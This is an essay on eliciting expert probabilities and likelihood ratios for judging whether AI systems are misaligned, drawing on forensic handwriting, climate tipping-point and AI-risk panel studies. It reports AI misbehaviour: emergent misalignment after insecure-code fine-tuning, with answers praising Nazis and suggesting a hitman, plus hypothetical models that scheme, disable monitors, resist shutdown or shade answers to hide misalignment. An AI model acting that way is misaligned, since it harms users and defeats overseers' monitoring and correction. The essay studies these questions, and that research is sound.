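If δ is 1 and c is 50%, the person's beliefs are exactly right. If δ is 0, the person believes every share is c. If δ is between 0 and 1, beliefs are pulled toward c. With δ at 0.5 and c at 50%, a true share of 1% becomes a belief of 9%, and 99% becomes 91%. Miscalibration is the distance between this curve and the truth. Imprecision is the scatter of the person's answers around that curve.

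Ranking people by average error can be misleading. One participant's curve was close to the truth, but their individual answers scattered so widely that they estimated 100% for a feature with a share of 1%. Another gave middling answers to almost everything and had a much lower average error. Martire and colleagues think the first participant's answers arguably reflected the truth better. An organizer could get a useful estimate by averaging the answers of many people like the first, since averaging removes scatter, but it would not help with people who always say 50%.

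The experts were better calibrated and more precise than the novices. Experts based in the US had an average error of 20 points and those elsewhere 22, a small difference for groups of eight and ten people. US novices did worse than novices elsewhere, with average errors of 28 and 24 points. Living in the US evidently doesn't teach people how common the features of American handwriting are. Similarly, an alignment researcher who uses a model every day may still have little idea how often it misbehaves.

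### Combining the examiners' answers

Martire and colleagues tried several ways of combining answers from 94 participants, 17 of them experts. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points. For comparison, the median expert's error was 20.4.

| Method | 8 US experts | All 17 experts | All 94 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 16.6 | 16.8 | 18.6 |
| Median | 16.4 | 16.1 | 15.7 |
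| Statistical model | 15.1 | 14.9 | 14.7 |

Averaging the experts' answers gave an error 3.6 points lower than the median expert's, and the model lowered it by another 1.9. Adding the novices' answers made the average less accurate but slightly improved the median and the model's estimates.

The model estimates the true shares and everyone's calibration curve together, without using any measured answers. It gives more weight to people whose answers scatter less, but most of its improvement over the average comes from correcting people's tendency to answer too close to the middle. This is attractive for AI panels, which may have few questions with known answers. However, the model had 60 answers per person, and it can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. Martire and colleagues give the example of phrenologists, who might have been very consistent in judging people's characters from their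 skulls.

The study asked for single estimates only. Nobody knows how often the examiners' 90% intervals would have contained the measured shares.

### Should a likelihood ratio come with a range?

Forensic scientists disagree about whether to give courts one likelihood ratio or a range. Suppose 9 of 880 sampled writers have a feature. Given sampling error alone, the true share could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.9%, so the ratio could be from about 50 to 210.

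In *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty in the assessment of a likelihood ratio*, Taroni, Bozza and colleagues argue that an expert should report the likelihood ratio as a single number rather than an interval. They accept that an expert can be unsure what share of writers have a given handwriting feature, because that share is a fact about the world. But the likelihood ratio, they argue, is made of the expert's own probabilities, which the expert gets by averaging over the possible shares, so it already includes that uncertainty. They also object that it isn't clear how a court should multiply its prior odds by an interval, and that reporting only the lower end is arbitrary.

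*Response paper to "The likelihood of encapsulating all uncertainty"* (Slooten and Berger, 2017) uses a formula for this average. If the expert initially considers every share equally probable, then finds m people with the feature and n without it, the ratio is (m + n + 3)/(m + 2). With m = 9 and n = 871, the ratio is about 80. With no data, it is 1.5, so ignorance weakens the evidence instead of producing a wide range.

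On the other side, *Uncertainty and LR* (2016) argues that a single number deprives courts of information they need to judge how reliable the evidence is. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, add that the number depends on the expert's choice of model, and that even professional statisticians can't objectively identify the right one. They want experts to show the range of ratios that all reasonable models produce and to state their criteria for "reasonable".

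Martire and another group of colleagues took a middle position. *On the likelihood of "encapsulating all uncertainty"* (2017) accepts that a confidence interval around a personal probability makes little sense, but argues that courts should still know how much qualified experts differ and how easily each would change their mind. In its example, two experts judge how rare the spelling "colour" is in an American city. One counts people from the UK, the other counts people known to use the spelling, and both arrive at a ratio of 100. When 100 new writing samples come in, half of them from British people who write "colour", the first expert's ratio falls to 67 and the second's to 11. Slooten and Berger reply that such a sample is almost impossible if it comes from the same city, where the earlier rate was about 1%. With realistic new samples, the second expert's ratio would stay between 67 and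 120. But they agree that experts should disclose their models, data and assumptions.

The case for a range seems stronger for AI than for handwriting. Slooten and Berger acknowledge that when data are scarce, the ratio depends heavily on what the expert assumed beforehand. There are hardly any data on misaligned systems. In the example with no data, the 1.5 comes entirely from the assumption that all shares are equally probable.

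*Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's current guidance for England and Wales, ties the form of an expert's answer to the evidence behind it. An expert with good data reports one number, and an expert with limited data gives an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable". An expert with only experience uses words and has to say that other experts might disagree. Most likelihoods for AI behavior would fall into this last group. A panel that wants to use Bayes' rule still needs numbers, so it should at least say which of them rest on experience alone.

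### Ranges for climate tipping points

Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 climate scientists filled in a computer questionnaire about tipping points, where a small further change can push part of the climate system into a different state. Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) report the results in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*. Nine of the scientists declined to give any probabilities, which left 43. The study discusses five events in detail:

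| Event | Gave a range | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic overturning circulation largely shuts down | 16 | 6 |
| Greenland becomes largely ice-free | 13 | 2 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrates | 14 | 1 |
| At least half of the Amazon rainforest dies back | 10 | 4 |
| Pacific shifts toward lasting El Niño-like conditions | 10 | 4 |

The scientists chose which events to answer questions about and rated their own expertise on each. Those who declined could say why. Some thought the models were inconclusive, and others thought the event wouldn't be dangerous. An AI panel should also let researchers decline and say why, because a forced answer from someone with no opinion looks the same as a real one.

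The definitions were quite exact. For the Atlantic, a certain deep-water flow had to fall by at least 80%. For the Amazon, the scientists had to assume people would clear no more than 20% of the forest. Because ice sheets can take many centuries to melt, the scientists were asked whether warming would trigger each event, meaning start it or make it inevitable. They answered separately for warming of less than 2°C, 2 to 4°C, and more than 4°C by 2200, relative to 2000.

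In the questionnaire, the scientists first said whether triggering or not triggering the event was more probable, then which verbal labels for probability were incompatible with their beliefs. They then gave conservative lower and upper bounds on the probability. These bounds were lower and upper probabilities, not the ends of a credible interval. The program checked the answers for consistency, and the scientists could revise them after seeing the compiled results.

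A third of the ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1, and a few covered nearly all of it. The scientists also disagreed with each other. They tended to split into two camps on El Niño under strong warming, depending on which climate models they trusted. One scientist thought the melting of Greenland could probably still be avoided in 2200 however warm it got, while most saw a probability of at least 0.5 under strong warming. Part of that disagreement may come from the question, which left each scientist to guess how temperatures would change after 2200.

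Wide ranges were still informative. The lower bound was zero in 71% of answers for the least warming but in only 10% for the most. With one exception, every scientist's bounds rose or stayed level as warming increased. Organizers can check for this kind of consistency without knowing the true answers. If alignment researchers give sabotage a higher probability when a model is closely watched than when it isn't, organizers should ask them why.

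### From many ranges to one lower bound

Kriegler and colleagues averaged the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately, using only bounds from the scientists who knew each subject best. Cooke's warning against averaging the ends of intervals doesn't apply here, because each bound is a probability. Weighting the scientists by past performance wasn't practical, and Kriegler and colleagues didn't trust equal weights. So they also let each weight vary between zero and twice its equal share, and used the weights that gave the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound.

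In a hypothetical panel of four with lower bounds of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, equal weights give a combined lower bound of 0.2. With the looser weights, the two lowest answers can share all the weight, which gives 0.05. This method limits the influence of a few alarmed experts, but it makes the range even wider.

They then worked out the probability that warming would trigger at least one of the five events. This is at least as high as the probability of the most likely event, and how much higher depends on how the events are connected. If two events each have a probability of 0.3 and are independent, the probability of at least one is 0.51. If the first event doubles the probability of the second, they happen together more often and the figure drops to 0.42. The questionnaire therefore included questions about how much each event would change the probability of the others.

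With equal weights, the lower bound on the probability of at least one event was 0.10 for the least warming, 0.36 for the middle range and 0.69 for the most. With the looser weights, the lower bounds were 0, 0.16 and 0.56. The upper bounds were almost all close to 1, so they were not useful.

The abstract gives 0.16 and 0.56 as conservative lower bounds. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's press release about the study, *The odds of tipping* (2009), turned 0.16 into a "one in six chance" that at least one event would happen. A panel on AI should expect its lower bounds to be reported the same way and publish the upper bound next to each one, even when the upper bound is 1.

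Most of these answers can never be scored, because the world will follow only one warming path, and even on that path it may be hard to observe that warming has triggered an event. The wide ranges don't prove that the scientists were suitably modest, since the bounds could still be in the wrong place. Kriegler and colleagues note that participation was voluntary and may have attracted people who were already worried about tipping points. This selection effect is even more obvious among alignment researchers, many of whom chose the field because they were worried about AI.

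### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The handwriting study had measured answers but no ranges, while the climate study collected conditional ranges that could not be checked against measured answers. An alignment panel could get both ranges and answers for ordinary behavior rates by giving its ranges shortly before a lab publishes its test results. For misaligned systems, the panel would have no measured answers, as in the climate study.

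Even the measurable part is harder for AI, because AI models change faster than people's handwriting. Johnson and colleagues note that younger people get less training in cursive, but that shift takes decades, so an examiner's experience stays useful in the meantime. A new version of an AI model can replace the old one within months. A jump from 1% to 50% would be bizarre for a city's spelling habits, but much less so for the rate of an AI behavior after a change in training. The non-US examiners did almost as well as the American ones, which is mildly encouraging for people judging a population they don't know firsthand. But handwriting in those examiners' countries may well differ less from American handwriting than one generation of AI models differs from the next.

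The samples also differ. The handwriting project counted features in the writing of hundreds of people, whereas 880 runs of one AI model are more like 880 pages by the same person. Researchers can use those runs to estimate precisely how often that model shows a behavior, but may still learn little about other models.

"Misaligned" covers many kinds of system. Lund and Iyer point out that when a hypothesis includes several scenarios, its likelihood is an average over them, weighted by how probable each one is if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a model that is plotting against its developers would disable a monitor in 60% of runs, and one that only games its tests would do so in 10%. If misaligned models are equally likely to be of either kind, the likelihood is 35%. If one in ten is plotting, it is 15%. Two researchers could therefore agree on both rates and still give likelihoods that differ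 by more than a factor of two, so organizers should ask for the weights as well as the rates.

Finally, people will know by 2200 how much the world has warmed, and therefore which of the climate scientists' answers applied, but they may never know whether an AI system was misaligned.

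## Surveys and panels on AI risk whose answers cannot yet be checked

For about a decade, surveys and panels have asked AI experts for probabilities. Nearly all the questions are about outcomes, such as human extinction or a successful cyberattack, and hardly any are about how an aligned or a misaligned system would behave. The answers therefore can't be used as likelihoods in Bayes' rule. But they show what happens when experts give numerical answers that nobody can check yet, and most of the same things could happen on a panel about AI behavior.

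### How much the wording matters

The largest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the methods of the 2023 survey. The team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them answered. The team randomly gave respondents different versions of some questions to measure how much the wording alone changed the answers.

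For some questions, the wording changed the answers greatly. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

The answers about extinction varied less. The median answers to three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power were 5% or 10%. The version with the 10% median named a cause, humans' inability to control advanced AI. That is narrower than extinction from AI for any reason, so it can't be more probable. Naming the cause may have brought it to mind, as listing causes of death did in Tversky and Koehler's experiment.

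Only 15% of the people contacted took part, so worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of advanced AI also had a median of 5%. This is a good reply for a broad survey, but it wouldn't work for a panel of alignment researchers, who would all have thought about the subject a great deal.

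People who rarely use probabilities may also write 5% when they mean something closer to 0.01%. This mistake could badly distort a likelihood ratio. If a misaligned system would show a behavior in half of all runs, the ratio is 10 when aligned systems show it in 5% of runs and 5,000 when they show it in 0.01%. Organizers could reduce the risk by offering a scale marked "1 in 20", "1 in 1,000" and "1 in 10,000", so that experts see the range below 5%.

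### Agreement instead of probability

Researchers have published very different probabilities of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Roman Yampolskiy's is 99%, while Yann LeCun's is effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out which beliefs go with such different conclusions, asking them to rate nine statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

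Respondents fell into two clusters, those who see AI as a tool that humans can control and those who see it as an agent that humans can't control. Safety researchers gave the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" an average rating of 1.29, while academics gave it 2.93. But they nearly agreed on the statement closest to a prediction about behavior, that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. Safety researchers averaged 3.71 and academics 3.35. Perhaps they disagree less about what AI systems will do than about whether people could cope with it.

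The sample is too limited to support that finding. All nine of the safety researchers' average ratings are multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven safety researchers rated the statements, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship program. Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about safety concepts, and suggests explaining those concepts better. But concern could instead lead to knowledge, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its risks.

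Ratings of agreement can't provide likelihoods. Of two people who strongly agree that self-preservation drives will emerge, one might expect a misaligned system to resist shutdown in 1% of runs and the other in 60%.

Asking for percentages doesn't help if the statement is vague. In 2026, 15 alignment researchers gave their credence in each statement in a set of short polls, which the organizers then opened to the public. One reader objected that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. He wanted to know, for instance, whether a claim that benchmarks will become useless meant 90% of them or 99.9%. Another participant changed an answer after learning from a comment what the organizers had meant. Panels of alignment researchers are rare, but the organizers asked this one for opinions on disputed positions, not for likelihoods of AI behaviors.

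### A distribution from each of 272 experts

The Delphi method collects anonymous answers over several rounds. Between rounds, participants see each other's answers and reasons and can change their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used it with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds.

The experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to September 2030. For each risk in their own area of expertise, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. They did this once assuming that organizations and governments would carry on as usual, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities,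 the average probability of catastrophe was 21.5% in the first scenario and about 12% in the second.

Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the panel's average of 21.5%. The interval shows how precisely the study measured that average, not the range of expert opinion. Suppose that 50 experts say 2% and another 50 say 40%. The average is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 25%, but none of the experts gave an answer in that interval. Adding more experts would narrow the interval without reducing the disagreement. In the actual study, the experts disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophe. An alignment panel should therefore publish each expert's answers, as well as any interval around the average.

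Some of the disagreement probably came from the questions. The "catastrophic" level included both a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion, so an expert who thought mainly about money could reasonably give it a much higher probability than one who thought about deaths. A loss of $50 billion didn't belong to any level, because "severe" stopped at $10 billion. The description of pragmatic precautions was deliberately brief, so each expert had to imagine their own. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, but the scale of harms covered only people and institutions. The experts interpreted the question about AI welfare so differently that Saeri and colleagues left the answers out of their charts.

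The format would suit likelihoods. An expert could spread 100 points over the possible rates of a behavior in misaligned systems, then do the same for aligned systems. The choice of bins would influence the answers, as it did in the laboratory, and rare behaviors would need narrow bins near zero.

### What happens when experts discuss their answers

The IDEA protocol is a version of the Delphi method with a live discussion. Its four letters stand for its steps:

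1. Investigate: each expert studies the material and answers privately, with reasons.
2. Discuss: the experts compare their answers and reasons with the help of a facilitator.
3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second answer.
4. Aggregate: the organizers combine the second answers mathematically.

The experts don't have to agree. The discussion is supposed to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence.

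Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the protocol in a two-hour online workshop. The experts estimated the probability that a cybercrime group would successfully develop and deploy malware with an AI model's help. All they knew about the model was the hardest puzzle it could reliably solve from Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking challenges. The organizers set the probability without AI at 25%, a figure they took from professional forecasters. The experts worked through five puzzles in order of difficulty, with seven and a half minutes for a first estimate, five for discussion and two and a half for a second estimate.

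Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the organizers excluded two of those for misunderstanding it. The remaining five had worked in two separate groups. These are their answers, in percent, for the fourth puzzle:

| Expert | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, first expert | 55 | 60 |
| Group A, second expert | 40 | 55 |
| Group A, third expert | 60 | 60 |
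| Group B, first expert | 35 | 33 |
| Group B, second expert | 32 | 33 |

Discussion reduced the spread within group A from 20 points to 5, and group B ended in complete agreement. But the gap between the groups' averages grew from about 18 points to 25. Anyone who saw only one group would have thought the experts were converging on the answer.

The groups had settled on different views of what the puzzles show. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought the same model would help only a little, because real malware development is messier than the puzzles. Alignment researchers could split in the same way over whether misbehavior in an artificial test is good evidence about a system's goals. With a dozen experts, organizers could run two separate discussions and publish both results. If the groups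 reached different answers, the organizers would at least know not to put much weight on the agreement within each group.

The workshop also showed how much detail a question needs. Participants asked how good the victim's defenses were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. One expert's estimate for the easiest puzzle fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion.

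In a later and larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 approached, estimated how AI would change a ransomware attack on a small business. The scenario had ten components, such as the number of attackers and the probability of getting into the victim's network. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, one for each component at each of five levels of AI capability, with a range and reasons for each estimate. The experts used the four-step question, and people with a record of accurate forecasting led the discussion. The organizers saved time by skipping probabilities that were already at least 85% without AI, but such a process still takes weeks or months.

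The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit. Likelihood ratios have no upper limit either, so a panel that seems to agree on its likelihoods may disagree widely on their ratio.

Murray and colleagues combined the answers by having a computer repeatedly pick one expert at random and draw values for every component from that expert's distributions. This pools the distributions with equal weights. It also keeps each expert's answers together, which a panel that collects likelihoods in pairs would need to do.

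Questions about what a hypothetical AI system would make possible have the same conditional form as likelihoods. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, came even closer to eliciting a likelihood ratio. They asked eight experts how much a scheming AI would raise the probability of a harmful human decision compared with a non-scheming one. But the size of the increase alone doesn't determine the ratio. A rise of 20 percentage points could be from 1% to 21%, a ratio of 21, or from 50% to 70%, a ratio of 1.4.

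### Checks that don't need the true answer

None of these panels weighted its experts by their answers to calibration questions. Murray and colleagues mention simple calibration exercises in their methodology paper, but these served to prepare the experts. The researchers instead looked for checks that don't require knowing the correct answers.

One check was whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the rest of the panel. The idea is that someone who disagrees with equally well-informed colleagues should be less sure. For each of the nine cybersecurity experts, Murray and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between how wide the expert's ranges were and how far the expert was from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts seemed to allow for the disagreement and others didn't.

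This is a weak test of judgment, because an expert who is right when everyone else is wrong would get a poor result for being confident. It is also flawed if the calculation mixed answers in different units. Estimates of damage in dollars have wide ranges and large distances from the average, while probabilities have narrow ranges and small distances, so range width and distance would be correlated even for an expert who paid no attention to the others.

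Murray and colleagues also tested whether a cybersecurity expert would object to false estimates. They gave the expert twelve probabilities for the steps of an attack, but first replaced three of the probabilities and their rationales with false ones. In one case they changed a best estimate from 90% to 25%. The expert objected to all three. However, the expert knew that some values might be false, and the result would be more informative with a count of objections to the nine original values. Those values were also estimates, so the test shows that the expert and the team had similar opinions. Calibration questions would have shown whether those opinions were right.

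Murray and colleagues hope to use predictions registered before experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out attacks. Such predictions would be a better source of truth.

When researchers publish their own probabilities and say how future evidence would change them, as Greenblatt did for scheming, readers can also check whether those probabilities are consistent. The current probability must equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each one is.

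As an invented example, suppose a researcher thinks there is a 25% chance that a system is misaligned and a 40% chance that a planned test will find sabotage. Finding sabotage would raise the researcher's probability of misalignment to 50%. A clean test must then lower it to about 8%, because 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 8.3% = 25%. If the researcher said it would be 20% after a clean test, their answers would be inconsistent, whether or not the system is misaligned.

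The same three numbers also imply both likelihoods:

- if the system is misaligned: 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.25 = 0.8
- if the system is aligned: 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.75 ≈ 0.27

The likelihood ratio is 3. Organizers could ask experts for likelihoods directly, ask separately how they would change their minds, and show them any mismatch. This might catch someone who has confused the two conditional probabilities, but it wouldn't catch a researcher whose wrong answers are consistent with each other.

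### Language models as stand-in experts

Because expert panels are slow and expensive, several teams have tried replacing the experts with language models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a Delphi process with simulated experts. The team started with this approach because it had neither access to human experts nor time to engage them. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models play every role, including the mediator. Each simulated expert has its own persona and gives an estimate, a plausible range and reasons.

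Organizers of a simulated panel can remove a piece of evidence or reword a question and run the same panel again, which they can't do with people who remember the first time. An alignment team could look for wordings that shift the answers this way before asking human experts, although a wording that shifts a language model's answers may not shift a person's.

For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues compared the nine human experts with five personas played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply when the components are combined, so if each of four components is 45% lower, the total is about eleven times lower. In the study, the humans' estimate of how much AI would increase the total risk was in some cases more than ten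 times the model's.

The simulated experts also disagreed less with each other and gave narrower ranges. This isn't evidence of better knowledge, since all five were personas of one model and shared its training and probably many of its mistakes. The model's estimate was sometimes lower for an AI that could solve harder puzzles, which makes no sense if that AI can also solve all the easier ones. The human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with difficulty, but this may be partly because they saw all the puzzles together. In the earlier workshop, where the puzzles came in order of difficulty, some participants said they had felt inclined to raise their estimate each time.

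A close match between simulated and human experts would be reassuring only if the humans were known to be right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, raises doubts about both groups. Few people have expertise in both AI development and a particular area of risk, and eliciting their judgments is expensive. AutoElicit, one method of simulating experts, was tested by its developers on well-defined tasks such as classifying patients, and questions about AI risk may be much more ambiguous. Benchmarks that compare human and AI forecasters haven't yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

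Using a model as a stand-in for an expert poses another problem when the questions are about misalignment, because the model may resemble the system under investigation. If a developer asks a misaligned model how often an aligned system would disable a monitor, the model might give a high number to make the behavior look innocent. Simulated panels seem useful for testing a questionnaire, but their answers shouldn't replace people's answers.

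### Whether to ask for probabilities at all

The surveys lend some support to the objection by Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that a single probability hides ignorance. Asking more people who don't know the answer doesn't produce knowledge, even though a median of 5% from thousands of researchers looks like a measurement. In the malware workshop, two groups with the same information ended up at about 58% and 33% because they disagreed about a premise that no one could test during the workshop. An overall average would have hidden this disagreement, which was the workshop's most useful finding.

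Instead of a single number, experts could give lower and upper probabilities. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues to use broad bands, each covering an order of magnitude. These would suit experts who can tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000 but not 2% from 3%. Organizers could also collect only the experts' reasons and the observations that would change their minds, without asking for numbers.

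AI Impacts replies that policy decisions already depend on guesses about the future, since anyone choosing between rushing a technology and regulating it carefully is guessing at the benefits and harms, usually without saying so. It still recommends treating the survey's numbers as rough estimates. Murray and colleagues add that a numerical forecast is easier to prove wrong than a verbal one. Experts who predict a tenfold increase in damage have to explain themselves if nothing happens, whereas a "significant" increase can mean almost anything.

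These replies show that someone has to weigh the evidence, and that is a good reason to do it openly. They don't show that the numbers are accurate, and the argument about being proved wrong doesn't help with likelihoods for misaligned systems, because those may never be checked. But an imprecise range can still be useful if every value in it leads to the same decision. For example, suppose a developer withdraws any model that is more likely misaligned than not. With the invented likelihood ratios of 2 to 60 from the beginning and a prior probability of 1%, the posterior is between about 2% and 38%, so the developer keeps the model whichever ratio is right. With the earlier prior of 10%, the posterior could be on either side of 50%, and the developer needs better evidence about how often aligned systems behave this way.

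## Predictions of AI behavior compared with measurements

A prediction about how a specific model will behave in a specific test can be checked within weeks. No published study appears to have compared alignment researchers' likelihood ranges for AI behaviors with the rates later measured. A few studies are similar, but in some of them the predictions came from language models or simulations rather than people.

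### A result that researchers didn't expect

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a smaller set of examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks for *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026, first released in February 2025). Every answer in the training data contained a security hole that nobody had asked for, and didn't mention it.

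After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code, it wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as most people would guess. Less predictably, its answers to ordinary questions also changed. They included praise for Nazi ideology, claims that AIs should enslave humans, and a suggestion that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they trained the model on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested. They suspect that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself.

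Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Asking beforehand helped because people who already know a result tend to remember having half expected it. But the team doesn't appear to have published the number of respondents or their ratings. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who supervised the work, called the exercise "a little survey" and said he knew of no theory that would have predicted the result.

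The team that discovered emergent misalignment didn't predict it either. Jan Betley writes in *Finding Emergent Misalignment* that they found it by accident while studying something else. One of the questions they later used gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no misaligned answers.

Surprise ratings are weak evidence about how well researchers are calibrated, because a surprise rating, like a rating of agreement, isn't a probability. The result also became famous because it was striking. Suppose a perfectly calibrated panel gives a 1% chance to each of 200 unusual outcomes. About two will happen, and those two will get the attention. Anyone who judges the panel only by those two will conclude that it is poorly calibrated.

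The same experiment could have supplied good calibration questions. An organizer could have asked experts what share of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers would be misaligned, and the same for other models. Misaligned answers were nearly absent in weaker models but reached about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. An expert who had seen only the weaker models' results would probably have given ranges much too low for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

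### Forecasting what fine-tuning will do

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark of more than 5,000 forecasting questions. Each question names one of 17 models, one of 32 training datasets and one of 16 failure modes, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure mode meaningfully more common.

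To get the answers, the team fine-tuned the models and measured what happened:

1. They gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions about the failure mode, 20 times each, before and after fine-tuning. Every question has exactly one misaligned option, and the measure is how often the model picks it.
2. They tested whether this share rose by more than chance would explain.
3. They checked that the rise was also larger than a threshold specific to the model and the failure mode.

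The answer is "yes" only if the rise is statistically significant and exceeds a threshold. The threshold is needed because with 200 questions a rise of half a percentage point can be statistically significant. To set it, the team fine-tuned each model on six harmless datasets, about subjects like geography and music theory, and measured how much the share changed. The threshold is the average change plus a multiple of its standard deviation, and the team chose the multiple so that, in cross-validation, harmless datasets would exceed the threshold no more than 5% of the time.

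The final test had 426 questions about the five most capable models and about datasets the forecasters hadn't trained on. The answer was "yes" for 22% of them. The team scored the forecasters by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Frontier models that only read the question and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast the effect of fine-tuning on themselves scored 0.448.

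Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster from four numbers:

- how often this failure mode had appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the dataset pushes a model toward this failure mode
- how strongly the dataset pushes toward whichever failure mode it favors most
- how often the model picked misaligned options before fine-tuning

An AI agent searched the dataset and wrote a report on it. A language model then used the report to assign the two numbers about the data. A simple statistical model, fitted to 2,336 earlier cases, turned the four numbers into a probability. The first row of this table is a calculation for comparison. Lower Brier scores are better.

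| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 22% for every question | 0.5 | 0.173 |
| Inkling, an open-weight model | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Inkling, trained on earlier answers | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four numbers | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Statistical model with the four numbers | 0.801 | 0.134 |

The directly prompted models seem to have done badly mostly because they lacked information. They were given 100 training examples and a description of the task, but no record of how often each failure mode appears and no careful analysis of the dataset. Once GPT-5.6 Sol was given the four numbers, it ranked the cases almost as well as the statistical model, but its probabilities were still worse than predicting 22% for every case. The comparison may be partly unfair, because the statistical model had learned from answers that already reflected the thresholds, while the prompted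 models were given the rule without the threshold values.

A panel of people could have the same problem, ranking behaviors sensibly but giving probabilities that are consistently too high. Organizers can fix this fairly easily if they have enough calibration questions to see the pattern. They could also give experts the base rates, preferably after the experts' first private answers, and use a simple statistical forecast as a standard the panel has to beat.

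The 426 questions provide less information than 426 independent questions would. They cover only 27 combinations of model and dataset, with about 16 questions each, and a dataset that makes a model misaligned in one way often does so in others. If questions about the same combination had a correlation of 0.3, all 426 would be equivalent to about 80 independent ones. Chen and colleagues estimated their error bars by resampling the questions individually, so the true uncertainty about the 0.801 is probably larger than they report.

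No people took part, and the forecasts were single probabilities. But the yes-or-no answers are based on measured percentages, which are well suited to range forecasts. For example, an organizer could tell experts how often a model picks the misaligned option before fine-tuning and ask for a 90% interval for how often it does so afterwards.

Choosing a misaligned answer on a multiple-choice test is different from misbehaving. Chen and colleagues used their forecaster to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, and models trained on the rest usually chose fewer misaligned answers than models trained on all of it. In longer, open-ended conversations run by an auditing tool, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. An expert who predicts multiple-choice results well may be worse at predicting how models behave in open-ended settings.

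### Experts predicting which method will win

Only one of these studies scored human experts on questions about AI research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) described pairs of research ideas, such as two ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and asked which had worked better on a set of benchmarks. They recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, including alignment. These researchers judged 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each.

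The majority vote of the five experts was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, which is no better than chance. Wen and colleagues' system, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to look up papers, was right for 29. With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be from 35% to 63%. The pairs may also have been unusually hard, since the same system was right for 77% of the full set of 1,585.

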